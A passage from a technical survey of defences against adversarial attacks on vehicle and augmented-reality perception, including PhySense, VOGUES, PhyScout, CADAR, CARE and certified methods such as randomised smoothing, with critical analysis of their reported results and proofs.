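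$$E=\sum_k\Big[\sum_{f}p(y_k\mid f)+\sum_{b\in B(y_k)}p_b(k)\,w_1(y_k)+\sum_{j}I_{kj}\,w_2(y_k,y_j)\Big]$$

The first term adds the probabilities that size and texture give to label $y_k$. The second adds the probabilities of behaviours that belong to that label, multiplied by a learned weight $w_1$. In the third, $I_{kj}$ is 1 if objects $k$ and $j$ interact, and $w_2$ is a learned weight for that pair of labels. The formula uses only whether two objects interact, not which of the 25 types of interaction it is. PhySense looks for the labels with the highest total.

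Suppose a patch makes the object detector label a car "pedestrian". The numbers here are invented, and size counts as a single piece of evidence:

| Evidence | Score for "pedestrian" | Score for "car" |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Texture, partly covered by the patch | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Behaviour, after weighting | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Interaction with the car behind | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.95 | 2.10 |

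The patch has changed the texture evidence, but the other three kinds of evidence outweigh it, so PhySense labels the object "car". Because the detector's label is "pedestrian", PhySense raises an alarm and proposes "car" as the correction.

PhySense also extends the graph through time by matching objects between frames, using the distance and overlap of their three-dimensional boxes. If an object's earlier label agrees with the detector's current one, PhySense keeps that label and uses its computing time on objects that are new or whose labels differ. Using earlier frames also helps when one frame is blurred or a passer-by briefly blocks the view.

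Speed was a design problem from the start. In the first version, the steps that the researchers timed took about 70 milliseconds in total, more than half of it for texture. They split the work into small tasks that run in parallel on several processor cores, and arranged the steps so that one can start on the next frame while a later one finishes the previous frame. The average time fell to 37 milliseconds, well within the usual 100-millisecond limit. But they measured this on a server with a powerful graphics card, and a car's computer has to run many other programs.

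### What the PhySense tests found

Yu and colleagues used real driving recordings from nuScenes and KITTI, and made their own in the CARLA simulator. They pasted in patches or simulated projections, warped to follow the angle of each vehicle. The object detector, YOLOv3, labelled each object as a bicycle, bus, pedestrian, car or truck. The test included only objects that YOLOv3 had labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. Each test case was a short sequence of frames.

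| Dataset and patch size | Attacked objects | Detected (%) | Corrected (%) | False alarms (%) | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, large | 15,810 | 99.65 | 98.34 | 5.14 | 41 |
| nuScenes, small | 16,833 | 100 | 98.15 | 4.76 | 44 |
| KITTI, large | 3,737 | 100 | 99.99 | 0 | 28 |
| KITTI, small | 4,263 | 100 | 99.99 | 0 | 26 |
| CARLA, large | 13,089 | 99.88 | 98.86 | 5.05 | 37 |
| CARLA, small | 13,252 | 99.85 | 98.94 | 5.23 | 32 |

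The project page by Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) gives an average correction rate of 98%, which fits these results better than the "over 99%" in the paper's introduction. The paper's miss rates for nuScenes are above 5%, which is also hard to reconcile with its correction rates, since those leave fewer than 2% of attacked objects mislabelled.

Removing size evidence lowered the correction rate from 98.3% to 70.2%, a larger drop than removing any other kind of evidence caused. This is probably because a flat patch can imitate another object's appearance much more easily than its size.

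A false-alarm rate of 5% per object is high for a busy street. With 20 objects in view and independent errors, PhySense would flag at least one correct label in 64% of scenes. Because attacks are rare, most alarms would be false. Many of its errors came from confusing cars with trucks, which are similar in size and behaviour. Yu and colleagues argue that these errors matter little because a self-driving car would treat both in much the same way. Merging the two classes would probably remove many false alarms, but the paper does not report testing this.

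The comparison with PercepGuard also shows how much results depend on the set-up. In Yu and colleagues' tests, PercepGuard detected 95.9% of attacks but raised false alarms on 23.3% of clean objects, compared with 5% in its own paper. It often mistook pedestrians and cyclists for vehicles. The patches changed the shape of the boxes, and attacks that worked in only some frames left gaps in the tracks, so slow objects appeared to jump forward at high speed. PhySense has a related weakness because it also relies on knowing where each object is. Its accuracy fell to 85.6% when the researchers replaced the camera-based boxes with boxes from a lidar system, which measures distance with laser light, because the lidar system sometimes missed objects even without an attack.

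The road tests consisted of 8.6 hours of driving in a Tesla Model 3. The researchers put adversarial patterns on a small car and an SUV using printed paper, screens in the boot and a projector, and drove through car parks, residential areas and main roads. They report that correction worked about as well as it did on the datasets, but slightly less well when other road users blocked the view. Processing took 39 milliseconds. As in the PercepGuard tests, screens and projectors often failed in daylight, so the researchers tested them in the dark.

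The researchers used the Tesla only to record video of the drives with its built-in cameras. They copied the files to a USB drive and later ran YOLOv3 and PhySense on them. The test therefore included real cameras, lighting and motion, but the researchers did not attack or protect Tesla's own driving software.

### VOGUES: an object should have its parts

An attack on a car's object tracker can mislead the car without changing an object's label. It can move the object's box so that a pedestrian in the road seems to be standing on the pavement. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) call this tracker hijacking in *VOGUES*. The moved box can follow a normal path, so a check on motion alone may accept it. Another attack, cooling-shrinking, makes the tracker lose its objects.

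The defence VOGUES relies on the fact that a person has a head and limbs and a vehicle has wheels and bumpers. Separate networks find these parts in the image, and VOGUES draws a box $A$ around each set. It then compares $A$ with each tracker box $B$ of the same class:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area shared by }A\text{ and }B}{\text{total area covered by }A\text{ and }B}$$

The two can match if this value is at least 0.5. VOGUES raises an alarm unless it can pair every tracker box with exactly one set of parts. If an attack moves a pedestrian's box away from the pedestrian, the pairing fails because the box no longer surrounds the pedestrian's limbs. If the boxes do match, a recurrent network checks whether the parts have moved naturally over the preceding frames.

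This check can detect hiding attacks, which the sentence method of Yin and colleagues largely missed on crowded photographs. A hidden person's parts are still in the image, and the networks that find them do not depend on the object detector. VOGUES detected 99.49% of attacks on pedestrians and 100% of attacks on vehicles in digital tests where the attackers did not know about it. The rates were the same for hijacking, cooling-shrinking, wrong labels and hiding, because none of these attacks disturbed the networks that find the parts.

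The physical tests involved a camera above a car's dashboard and a security camera over a building entrance. The attackers used a projector or a screen on the back of a vehicle. VOGUES detected all 32 successful attacks on pedestrians and 63 of 69 on vehicles, or 94% overall. The misses were mostly distant vehicles in the dark. VOGUES processed 23 frames a second on a laptop.

The false-alarm rate was 1.78% on driving scenes and 2.98% on images for the surveillance task. The paper also gives an overall rate of 3.29%, which cannot be right if it combines the other two. Muller and colleagues also tested earlier defences against the same kinds of attack. PercepGuard, SCEME and KEMLP detected none of the hijacking or cooling-shrinking attacks, but they detected between 82% and 99% of attacks that changed a stop sign's label to "pedestrian".

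VOGUES cannot detect a realistic picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road, because the picture also has a head and limbs. PercepGuard might detect the picture if it moved unnaturally.

To use VOGUES on a new class of object, someone has to define the object's parts and train a network to find them. Muller and colleagues say the method needs no application-specific knowledge, since the principle applies to any object with recognisable parts, but this is true only of the matching step. They defined and detected parts for people and vehicles, sketched the approach for traffic signs and lights, and note that irregular objects such as trees would be harder. A factory could probably apply the method to a machine with fixed parts, but not to a heap of scrap.

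### PhyScout: the street should move as the car does

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *PhyScout*, rely on a fact that applies to any moving camera: when the camera moves, the fixed parts of the scene must shift in a predictable way. PhyScout picks out distinctive points in successive frames, such as the corner of a window, and calculates their positions in three dimensions. It then uses the car's estimated motion to predict where each point should appear in the next frame. If $\hat z_i$ is the predicted position of point $i$ and $z_i$ the observed one, the average error over $n$ points is

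$$e=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z_i-\hat z_i\rVert$$

If someone sends false GPS signals that place the car on another street, the predictions no longer fit the camera image and the error rises. A slow, deliberate drift in the reported position produces a smaller mismatch. PhyScout also checks for objects that appear or vanish suddenly, for wrong labels, and for labels that flicker between frames because an attack works only at certain distances and angles. Together, these checks cover attacks on GPS, lidar, radar and motion sensors as well as cameras.

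Xu and colleagues tested PhyScout in CARLA with the driving software Apollo, on recorded datasets and with a physical vehicle. They report that it detected all the types of attack in under 100 milliseconds and ran on a single ordinary processor without a graphics card. The geometric part needs no list of classes, so a warehouse robot or a drone could use it too. But geometry can't distinguish a stop sign from a speed limit sign on the same post, so catching a wrong label requires knowledge about the object itself.

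### CADAR: when the target is a person

Augmented reality headsets and phones add virtual text and objects to the user's view. An attacker who controls these additions could cover a "no parking" sign with "free parking" or hide an exit sign. Such attacks could mislead the user, whereas the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes that a human observer would not be fooled. *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Interpretable Cognitive Attack Detection in Augmented Reality* (Chen, Andreyev and colleagues, 2025) calls these cognitive attacks and introduces CADAR to detect them.

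CADAR uses vision and language models, including GPT-4.1, to produce a graph of the relevant objects in each video frame and their relations. Each object has a written description, visual features, a score for its importance to the user's task and a score from −3 to +3 for how reasonable its presence is. CADAR then matches the objects with those in earlier frames.

To detect changed text or appearance, CADAR converts the new description and visual features into vectors and compares each with earlier, apparently clean observations of the same object. It uses the same kind of distance as LOGICDEF. This distance accounts for the covariance of the earlier observations, so a change counts for more if the feature has been stable. CADAR reports an attack when the distance exceeds a threshold that clean observations should exceed only 1% of the time. The rules for the other attacks are simpler. CADAR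 reports a removal if an important object is missing for two frames in a row, and an addition if a new object has a low reasonableness score.

Vision-language models often describe the same object differently from one frame to the next, and a particle filter reduces this noise. A particle filter normally tracks something uncertain with a large set of weighted guesses. In CADAR, the guesses are the earlier observations of an object, and those most similar to the new one get the most weight. For a score $a_j$ from an earlier frame and a new score $a^*$, the weight is

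$$w_j\ \propto\ \exp\Big(-\frac{(a_j-a^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the earlier scores. CADAR draws a new sample according to these weights and stores its average. If the earlier reasonableness scores were 2, 2, 2, 2 and −1, and the new one is 2, the stray −1 gets only 1% or 2% of the weight. In a test on 12 videos, accuracy on visual changes fell from about 81% to 55% as more frames went without this step.

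The main test used 160 short videos of scenes such as motorways, laboratories, building sites and offices. The researchers filmed some through a headset in real surroundings and others from a monitor showing a background picture with virtual content. CADAR identified the type of attack with 80.1% accuracy. Google's Gemini 2.5 reached 69.4%, OpenAI's o3 39.2%, and two purpose-trained video classifiers about 42%. The comparison is uneven because the researchers scored CADAR on each frame and the other models on each whole video. Gemini was better than CADAR at detecting added objects, at 90.5% compared with 82.1%.

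CADAR covers many settings without hand-written rules for each, but it has to collect knowledge about each scene before an attack begins. Its accuracy on text changes rose from about 55% with three reference frames to about 80% with 11. If a false sign is there from the first frame, CADAR will treat it as normal unless the sign's meaning seems unreasonable.

The main results don't include a false-alarm rate. If the 1% threshold worked as intended, a frame with ten objects and two independent tests for each would have an 18% chance of a false alarm. *Perception Graph for Cognitive Attack Reasoning in Augmented Reality* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller demonstration, which measured how far the meaning of a farm-drone display had moved from ten reference frames. An altered route, a fake control panel and a deleted map were between 2.9 and 6.2 standard deviations from normal.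 These are large changes, and a false sign with one letter changed would be much harder to detect.

### From recorded drives to the road

The five defences were tested under quite different conditions, and most of the physical tests used recordings.

| Defence | Existing or simulated scenes | Physical test |
|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | BDD100K, CARLA | Screen and projector, moving vehicles, 45 attacks |
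| PhySense | nuScenes, KITTI, CARLA | Paper, screen and projector, 8.6 hours of driving |
| VOGUES | BDD100K, photographs of people | Screen and projector, car and security camera, 101 attacks |
| PhyScout | CARLA with Apollo, recorded datasets | A physical vehicle |
| CADAR | Virtual content filmed on a monitor | Headset in real surroundings |

Pasting patches into existing video allows tens of thousands of trials, but every patch appears exactly as the researchers computed it. Filming a real patch adds glare, imperfect colours and obstructed views, which can weaken both the attack and the defence. With either method, the defence analyses recorded video, so it cannot affect the drive.

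A deployed defence would have to act on its alarms. Muller and colleagues suggest that a car could drive more cautiously after one alarm and hand control to a person after several in a row. Whether this prevents more accidents than it causes depends on the false-alarm rate and on how drivers respond, and driver response cannot be measured from recordings. Yu and colleagues came closest to testing this when they ran PhySense inside a simulated car. The car's path changed by less than three centimetres on average along each axis, so the delay from the extra computing did not disturb the steering. The test did not measure whether the car avoided a collision during an attack.

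The systems attacked in these tests also differ from those on the road. PercepGuard, PhySense and VOGUES all protected YOLOv3, an openly available detector from 2018, and the researchers counted only attacks that had already fooled it. Commercial systems can respond very differently, as Wang and colleagues found when they tested published hiding attacks on real cars. The papers on PercepGuard, PhySense, VOGUES and CADAR report no results from a deployed product, such as the number of false alarms in a month of ordinary driving or an attack stopped on a public road.

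## Proofs and certified guarantees

A proof can cover every attack that meets its conditions, including attacks nobody has invented yet, whereas a road test covers only the attacks that were tried. The value of a proof therefore depends on how realistic its conditions are. For defences that use domain knowledge, some proofs assume that detectors fail independently, and others cover only very small changes to the image.

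### KEMLP's theorem

Gürel and colleagues proved several results about when auxiliary models make KEMLP more accurate. The simplest concerns a main model that is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones. KEMLP combines it with $n$ permissive models, whose evidence is sufficient for the label, and $n$ preventive models, whose evidence is necessary for it.

Let $\alpha$ be the rate of right signals. For a permissive octagon detector, this is the chance that it reports an octagon on a real stop sign. For a preventive one, it is the chance that it finds no octagon on another sign. Let $\epsilon$ be the rate of wrong signals, which is the chance that the permissive detector reports an octagon on another sign, or that the preventive one misses the octagon on a stop sign. If all auxiliary models have the same two rates on clean and attacked images, and stop signs make up half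 of the images, the paper gives this lower limit on KEMLP's accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy}\ \geq\ 1-\exp\big(-2n(\alpha-\epsilon)^2\big)$$

With $\alpha=0.8$, $\epsilon=0.3$ and five models of each type, the limit is $1-e^{-2.5}$, or about 0.92. The gap between the rates matters more than the number of models because the formula squares the gap. With a gap of 0.2, the same ten models guarantee only 0.33, and reaching 0.92 again would require 32 models of each type.

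The formula as printed cannot hold in every case. In this setting, KEMLP amounts to a majority vote among $2n$ models. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent votes is likely to stray from its average, gives an exponent of $-n(\alpha-\epsilon)^2$, half the printed one. With 100 models of each type, $\alpha=0.6$, $\epsilon=0.4$ and equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the printed formula allows an error rate of at most 0.03%, but the vote is wrong about 0.2% of the time. The figure of 0.92 for five models is still true, since the exact accuracy is 0.923 even if every tie counts as an error. Accuracy still approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of models grows, but at half the printed rate.

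The theory also explains how mediocre auxiliary models can help. In the best set of weights, an auxiliary model's weight is at least

$$\log\frac{\alpha(1-\epsilon)}{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}$$

where $\alpha$ is its lowest rate of right signals and $\epsilon$ its highest rate of wrong ones, across clean and attacked images. A detector that keeps rates of 0.8 and 0.3 under attack has a weight of at least 2.23. For a detector that is 99% reliable on clean images but falls to 0.4 and 0.3 under attack, the guaranteed weight is only 0.44.

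Another theorem gives a sufficient condition for KEMLP to beat its main model. With rates of 0.8 and 0.3 and equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the condition requires 14 auxiliary models of each type. This requirement is much stricter than necessary, since one model of each type would already raise accuracy from 50% to 75%. KEMLP's road-sign system has one rule of each type per sign, so its laboratory results provide little evidence about what happens as $n$ grows.

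### Five copies of one detector

All these results assume that the models err independently, given the true label and whether the image is clean or attacked. Suppose a system runs five copies each of one permissive and one preventive detector, with rates of 0.8 and 0.3. With $n=5$, the formula still gives 0.92, but copies of the same detector always agree, so the ten votes contain no more information than two.

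The two original detectors both support the right answer with probability $0.8\times0.7=0.56$. With probability 0.38 they cancel out, and the output is the main model's answer. Since the main model is always wrong on attacked images, accuracy on them is 56%, whether there are 50 or 500 copies.

Although real auxiliary models are not exact copies, networks with similar designs and training images often share weaknesses, as attack transfer shows. KEMLP's separate preprocessing for borders and contents probably reduces this overlap. Another problem is that researchers can measure the rates $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ only on attacks they already have. If a new kind of attack lowers $\alpha$ from 0.8 to 0.4, the proof is still correct, but its guarantee for these detectors almost disappears.

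### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no assumption about how networks fail. It turns any classifier into a new one that adds random noise to the image, classifies the result, repeats this thousands of times and outputs the most frequent label. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel value. If the top label wins a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up a share $p_B$, no change to the image smaller than

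$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the output. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28. With $\sigma=1$, a top share of 0.9 and a runner-up share of 0.1, the radius is $\tfrac12(1.28+1.28)=1.28$. The size of a change here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values, known as the $\ell_2$ distance.

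The guarantee works because an attacker who moves the image by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same distance. If $r$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the votes cannot change much. The top label's share stays at or above

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-r/\sigma\big)$$

In the example, a move of 1 leaves the top label with at least 61% of the votes. A move of 1.28 could reduce its share to 50%, and another label could then tie with it.

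Nobody can compute the vote shares exactly, so researchers estimate them from a sample. *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) applied smoothing to a system with rules, using 10,000 noisy copies of each animal photograph and 100,000 of each input in its other tasks. It calculated a lower limit for $p_A$ with 99.9% confidence and gave no certificate if this limit was 0.5 or less. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit is 0.9993, which caps the radius at about $3.2\sigma$.

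A larger radius therefore requires more noise, which makes images harder to recognise. CARE's accuracy on unattacked animal photographs fell from 96.6% with $\sigma=0.25$ to 87.0% with $\sigma=1$.

### How CARE reasons with its rules

In CARE, a main model predicts the animal and auxiliary models predict attributes, such as whether it is furry. CARE treats all of these predictions as uncertain, so a rule can overturn an auxiliary model's output as well as the main model's. KEMLP instead takes the auxiliary outputs as given and chooses one final label.

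The reasoning module is a Markov logic network, which attaches weights to logical rules and gives a probability to every possible combination of true and false statements. For statements $t_1,\dots,t_L$, each 1 if true and 0 if false, the probability is

$$P(t_1,\dots,t_L)=\frac1Z\exp\Big(\sum_i t_i\log\frac{z_i}{1-z_i}+\sum_f w_f\,f(t)\Big)$$

Here $z_i$ is a model's confidence in statement $i$. The term $f(t)$ is 1 if rule $f$ holds and 0 otherwise, and $w_f$ is the rule's weight. The constant $Z$, the sum over all combinations, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

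Suppose an attack on a photograph of a dolphin makes the main model 80% confident that it shows a panda, while the auxiliary model gives "furry" a confidence of only 10%. The rule "if it is a panda, it is furry" has weight 2. There are four combinations:

| Panda | Furry | Score before dividing by $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 7.39 |
| No | Yes | 0.82 |
| Yes | No | 4.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 3.28 |

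The two combinations with a panda total 7.28 out of 15.49, so the probability of "panda" falls from 0.80 to 0.47. A second attribute with the same numbers would lower it to 0.16. The rule also works in the other direction, raising the probability of "furry" from 0.10 to 0.26.

CARE's animal task has 163 statements, one for each of 50 animals, 85 attributes and 28 larger groups such as big cats. That gives about $10^{49}$ combinations of true and false. Exact inference in a Markov logic network is #P-complete, and no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Smoothing adds to the work because the system has to repeat the inference for every noisy copy.

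Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a graph convolutional network to approximate the answer. Like SCEME's network, it passes messages between connected nodes. Each statement is a node, and an edge joins two statements that appear in the same rule. Each node starts with a learned list of 512 numbers multiplied by the model's confidence in the statement. After two rounds of updates, the network outputs a probability for each statement. The computation grows in proportion to the number of rules instead of the number of combinations.

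Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the rule weights stay fixed, and the graph network learns a distribution $Q$ that makes this average as large as possible:

$$\mathbb E_{Q}\Big[\sum_f w_f\,f(t)-\log Q(t)\Big]$$

The sum rewards combinations that satisfy heavily weighted rules, and here it includes the models' confidences as one-statement rules. The other term discourages $Q$ from putting all its probability on a few combinations. The researchers also reward the network for matching the true labels of the training images.

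In the second step, the graph network stays fixed. The program draws combinations from $Q$ and adjusts the rule weights to make those combinations more likely. To avoid summing over all combinations, it uses the probability of each statement given the others that share a rule with it.

Once trained, CARE runs only the models and the graph network. It does not check its output against the rules, so a certificate guarantees that the output stays the same but not that it obeys every rule. The final answer may also depend heavily on the training on true labels.

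### CARE's certified accuracy

Zhang and colleagues tested CARE on animal photographs, images of five-letter words, German road signs and PDF files that might contain malware. They compared it with several smoothed classifiers, including an ensemble called SWEEN and adversarially trained networks. Another baseline, a multi-task network, learned the same extra labels as CARE's auxiliary models but had no reasoning module.

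The table gives certified accuracy in percent, at the radius the paper highlights for each task. For PDF files, the radius is how many of the 3,514 yes-or-no features the attacker may change.

| Task | Rules | Radius | Best baseline without extra labels | Multi-task network | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1,590 | 2.0 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 61.8 |
| Words | 1,050 | 0.5 | 24.8 | 11.8 | 73.6 |
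| Road signs | 58 | 0.4 | 83.3 | 81.3 | 84.4 |
| PDF malware | 40 | 7 features | 22.6 | 53.8 | 54.5 |

CARE's improvement over the baselines is largest on words, where the rules are unusually strong. Every image shows one of 50 known five-letter words, and any three letters are enough to identify the word, so the system can misread two letters and still find the right one. Even without an attack, the best baseline read only 55.6% of the words correctly at the noise level used for the table, compared with 97.2% for CARE.

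On animals, too, much of CARE's advantage exists before any attack. Under heavy noise, the baseline in the table labels 54.0% of unattacked photographs correctly, and the matching version of CARE labels 85.4% correctly. The gap narrows from 31 points to 26 at a radius of 2.0. The attributes and rules mainly help CARE recognise noisy photographs, which in turn raises its certified accuracy.

CARE improved results on road signs by only 1.1 points, or about five of the 486 test images, and it did not lead the best baseline by more than 1.4 points at any radius. KEMLP's gains on the same 12 signs were much larger, but they were measured against particular attacks and were not certified. CARE's auxiliary models process the same noisy image as its main model, without KEMLP's steps for isolating borders and contents, so the difference is consistent with the suspicion that much of KEMLP's gain came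 from preprocessing.

The malware result is weak evidence that reasoning helps. The paper's headline result is a rise from 22.6% with SWEEN to 54.5% with CARE at a radius of seven features, but the multi-task network reaches 53.8% with the same extra labels and no rules. The 0.7-point difference is about four of 615 files. CARE's lead over SWEEN is also largest at seven features, at 31.9 points, compared with 6.2 at six features and 4.6 at eight. The rules helped more at some other radii, with a lead of 4.7 points over the multi-task network at five features.

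For animals and words, the multi-task network did worse than the best ordinary baseline, so extra labels alone do not explain CARE's advantage. The rules may explain it, but so may CARE's use of many separate networks where the multi-task baseline has one. In a closer comparison on animals, Zhang and colleagues kept the separate networks and replaced the graph network with a linear classifier. Certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 fell to between 34.0% and 36.4%, depending on how they had trained the main model. However, the figures for one version of this linear classifier are identical to those of the multi-task network at every radius and noise level, so one of the two sets is probably a mistake. A linear classifier is also a weaker learner than a two-layer network, with or without rules. Shuffling the graph network's edges, so that "panda" had a link to "flippers", would test the knowledge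 more directly.

The same design worked on four unrelated subjects, which is more than KEMLP achieved, but each subject needed new rules and new auxiliary models. Reuse was easiest where the knowledge was already written down. For animals, the dataset listed the attributes of every species, and WordNet supplied the groups. For words, the spelling supplied the rules. The researchers chose 20 attributes for road signs and 14 features for PDF files by hand.

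### How small the certified changes are

A smoothing certificate applies to CARE as a whole and holds even against attackers who know all the rules and try to fool every model at once. It is much stronger than KEMLP's theorem, but it holds only within the certified radius.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 2.0 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels lets an attacker change every value by about 1.3 of the 255 brightness steps. For road signs of 32 by 32 pixels, a radius of 0.4 allows about 1.8 steps. The weakest pixel attack in KEMLP's tests changed each value by up to 4 steps, which can add up to a distance of 0.87. At a radius of 0.9, CARE's certified accuracy on road signs is 63.0%, the same as the best baseline's.

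Stickers are far outside this range. Changing a single pixel from black to white moves the image a distance of 1.73. Changing every colour value in a 20-by-20-pixel patch by half the brightness range moves it about 17. CARE's certificates therefore don't cover the stickered stop sign, even though the octagon rule might well correct its label.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computing. The animal system has at least 86 large networks, so certifying one photograph with 10,000 noisy copies requires at least 860,000 network runs. A system that only needs a label could use fewer copies, but certifying every frame would be too slow for a camera that records ten frames a second.

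### Certifying the reasoning step by itself

*End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) analyses an alternative, which is to certify each model separately and then calculate how much the combined answer could change. Smoothing gives a range for each model's confidence. If a smoothed model gives "gorilla" a probability of 0.9 and the attacker can change the image by a distance of up to $\sigma$, the probability stays between 0.61 and 0.99. The remaining task is to find the worst combination of values within these ranges.

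Deciding whether a small change to the inputs can move the final probability by more than $\delta$ is, in general, at least as hard as inference. Yang and colleagues proved that a program that could decide this quickly could also be used to calculate the probability.

Let $Z_1$ be the total score of all combinations in which the answer is "yes", and $Z_0$ the total for "no". Multiplying every "yes" score by $e^{\beta}$ changes the probability of "yes" to

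$$\frac{e^{\beta}Z_1}{Z_0+e^{\beta}Z_1}$$

A small change in $\beta$ has its largest effect when this probability is one half, and at that point $e^{\beta}=Z_0/Z_1$. One can find this point by running the program with different values of $\beta$ and $\delta$, then calculate the ratio and, from it, the original probability. A fast general method for certifying Markov logic networks would therefore also make inference in them fast, and that inference is #P-hard.

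The result rules out a method that is efficient for every rule set, unless these counting problems turn out to be easy, but many rule sets are small or have a simple structure. Where exact inference is feasible, Yang and colleagues calculate upper and lower limits on the final probability. That probability is a ratio, and the attacker's change affects both its numerator and denominator. Their method considers the worst case for each separately, which makes the problem easier but the limits looser. Penalties for letting the two cases differ tighten the limits. For Bayesian networks shaped like binary trees, they can calculate exact limits by working up from the bottom of the tree.

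They tested the method on photographs of 18 kinds of primate, with 25 models for the species and the groups they belong to. Rules such as "a gorilla is a great ape" and "nothing is both a monkey and a lemur" came from WordNet. The table gives the results for $\sigma=0.25$ and a radius of 0.5, as percentages of yes-or-no answers about a class.

| Share of models under attack | With rules: certified and correct | With rules: certified but wrong | Single smoothed model: certified and correct |
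|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76.2 | 8.7 | 20.2 |
| 20% | 59.9 | 4.8 | 20.2 |
| 30% | 53.2 | 2.2 | 20.1 |
| 50% | 34.2 | 2.0 | 20.0 |

The rules raised certified accuracy considerably, but they also produced certificates for wrong answers, which the single model never did in this test. A certificate guarantees only that an attack cannot change the answer, not that the answer is correct.

The main weakness is the assumption, in the first column, that the attack affects only a random share of the models, such as 10%. This is a milder form of KEMLP's independence assumption. But all 25 models process the same photograph, so an attacker who alters it alters every model's input. The advantage of the rules shrinks steadily as more models come under attack.

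Yang and colleagues also describe a limit of the domain knowledge. If an attack completely fools the gorilla model, the rules may be unable to separate gorillas from chimpanzees and orangutans, since all three are great apes. Melacci and colleagues had a similar problem with CIFAR-100, where predicting a wrong class along with that class's group broke no rule.

### Guaranteeing a set of labels

*COLEP* (2024) changes both the reasoning module and the form of the guarantee. Its reasoning module consists of probabilistic circuits, which are networks of additions and multiplications that represent a probability distribution. A circuit computes a probability exactly in one pass, so inference is fast as long as the circuit is not too large.

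Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single label. The method usually sets a threshold using a separate collection of labelled images, then includes enough labels for the set to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For example, the system might add labels from the most to the least likely until their probabilities total at least 0.9. With 0.60 for "stop", 0.35 for "yield" and 0.05 for everything else, the set would be "stop or yield". A car could respond safely by slowing down.

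An attack could push the true label out of the set. *COLEP* therefore calculates upper and lower limits for each label's probability after the reasoning step, assuming the image changes by at most a distance $\delta$, and uses these limits to build a certified set. This set must allow for the worst case, so it tends to contain more labels. A set that lists every road sign would always contain the right one but be useless to a driver, so the average set size matters as much as the guarantee.

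Conformal prediction also assumes that new images resemble those used to set the threshold. A threshold set using images of German streets may not give the same guarantee in Britain, whichever rules the system uses.

### Which component determines robustness

A system with both neural networks and a reasoning module could fail in either. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, examined which of the two matters for a design without a main model. A neural network recognises attributes such as colour and shape, and a probabilistic circuit gives the probability of each class for every combination of attributes. The probability of class $y$ for image $x$ is

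$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{a_1,\dots,a_K}P(y\mid a_1,\dots,a_K)\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(a_k\mid x)$$

An attack on the image can change only the factors $P(a_k\mid x)$, which come from the neural network. The circuit never receives the image, so its table of classes and attributes stays the same. To measure the effect, Chen and Zhao use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. They proved that the worst-case shift in the class prediction, averaged over images, is no larger than the sum of the worst-case shifts in the attributes:

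$$\Delta_{\text{class}}\ \leq\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

If an attacker can shift each of four attributes by at most 0.05, the class prediction shifts by at most 0.20. The proof assumes that the attributes are independent of one another for a given image.

The limit depends only on the attribute recogniser, and adding the circuit does not weaken it. But the circuit does not necessarily repair anything either. If an attacker can completely change one attribute, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. This suggests that designers would gain more from making an attribute detector more robust, such as the one for octagons, than from building a more elaborate reasoning module.

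Chen and Zhao then changed how the system combines the two parts, so that it could tolerate some wrong attributes. Suppose a no-entry sign has the attributes red, circle and slash, and an attack changes "red" to "blue". No sign in the dataset is a blue circle with a slash, so the original system has little evidence for any class. The new version, RNPC, counts the combination towards the nearest valid one, which is the no-entry sign. If any two classes differ in at least $d$ attributes, it can correct up to

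$$r=\Big\lfloor\frac{d-1}{2}\Big\rfloor$$

wrong ones, the same number as an error-correcting code. With $d=3$ it can correct one wrong attribute, and with $d=5$ it can correct two.

In a test on images of five handwritten digits in a row, where the task was to predict their sum, a strong attack on one digit reduced the original system's accuracy to below 40%, while RNPC stayed above 80%. The researchers had arranged the dataset so that any two valid rows differed in all five digits. Real categories rarely differ this much. Speed limit signs for 20 and 50 may differ only in the number they show, which makes $d$ equal to 1 and leaves no room for correction.

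Chen and Zhao also proved a smaller upper limit on total variation distance for RNPC than for the original system, under an added condition on how randomly the recogniser behaves. For five digits with ten possible values each, the two limits differ by a factor of 50,000. But total variation distance can never exceed 1, so the larger limit is often uninformative, and comparing upper limits does not show how much the systems differ.

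One experiment with RNPC shows the risk of pursuing robustness alone. When the model was set to tolerate five wrong digits out of five, its output no longer depended on the image, so it was perfectly robust but had an accuracy of 29.9% on both clean and attacked images.

On road signs, RNPC did no better than the original system, and their advantage over other attribute-based models faded as attacks grew stronger. The sign dataset had $d=3$, so RNPC should have been able to correct one wrong attribute. But an attack on one attribute also damaged the recognition of others, so the attributes failed together, much like the five copies of one detector. For example, all the diamond-shaped signs in the dataset were white, so the network may have learned to use the shape as evidence for the colour. Training on images in which an attack had altered one random attribute reduced this side effect and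 made both systems more robust.

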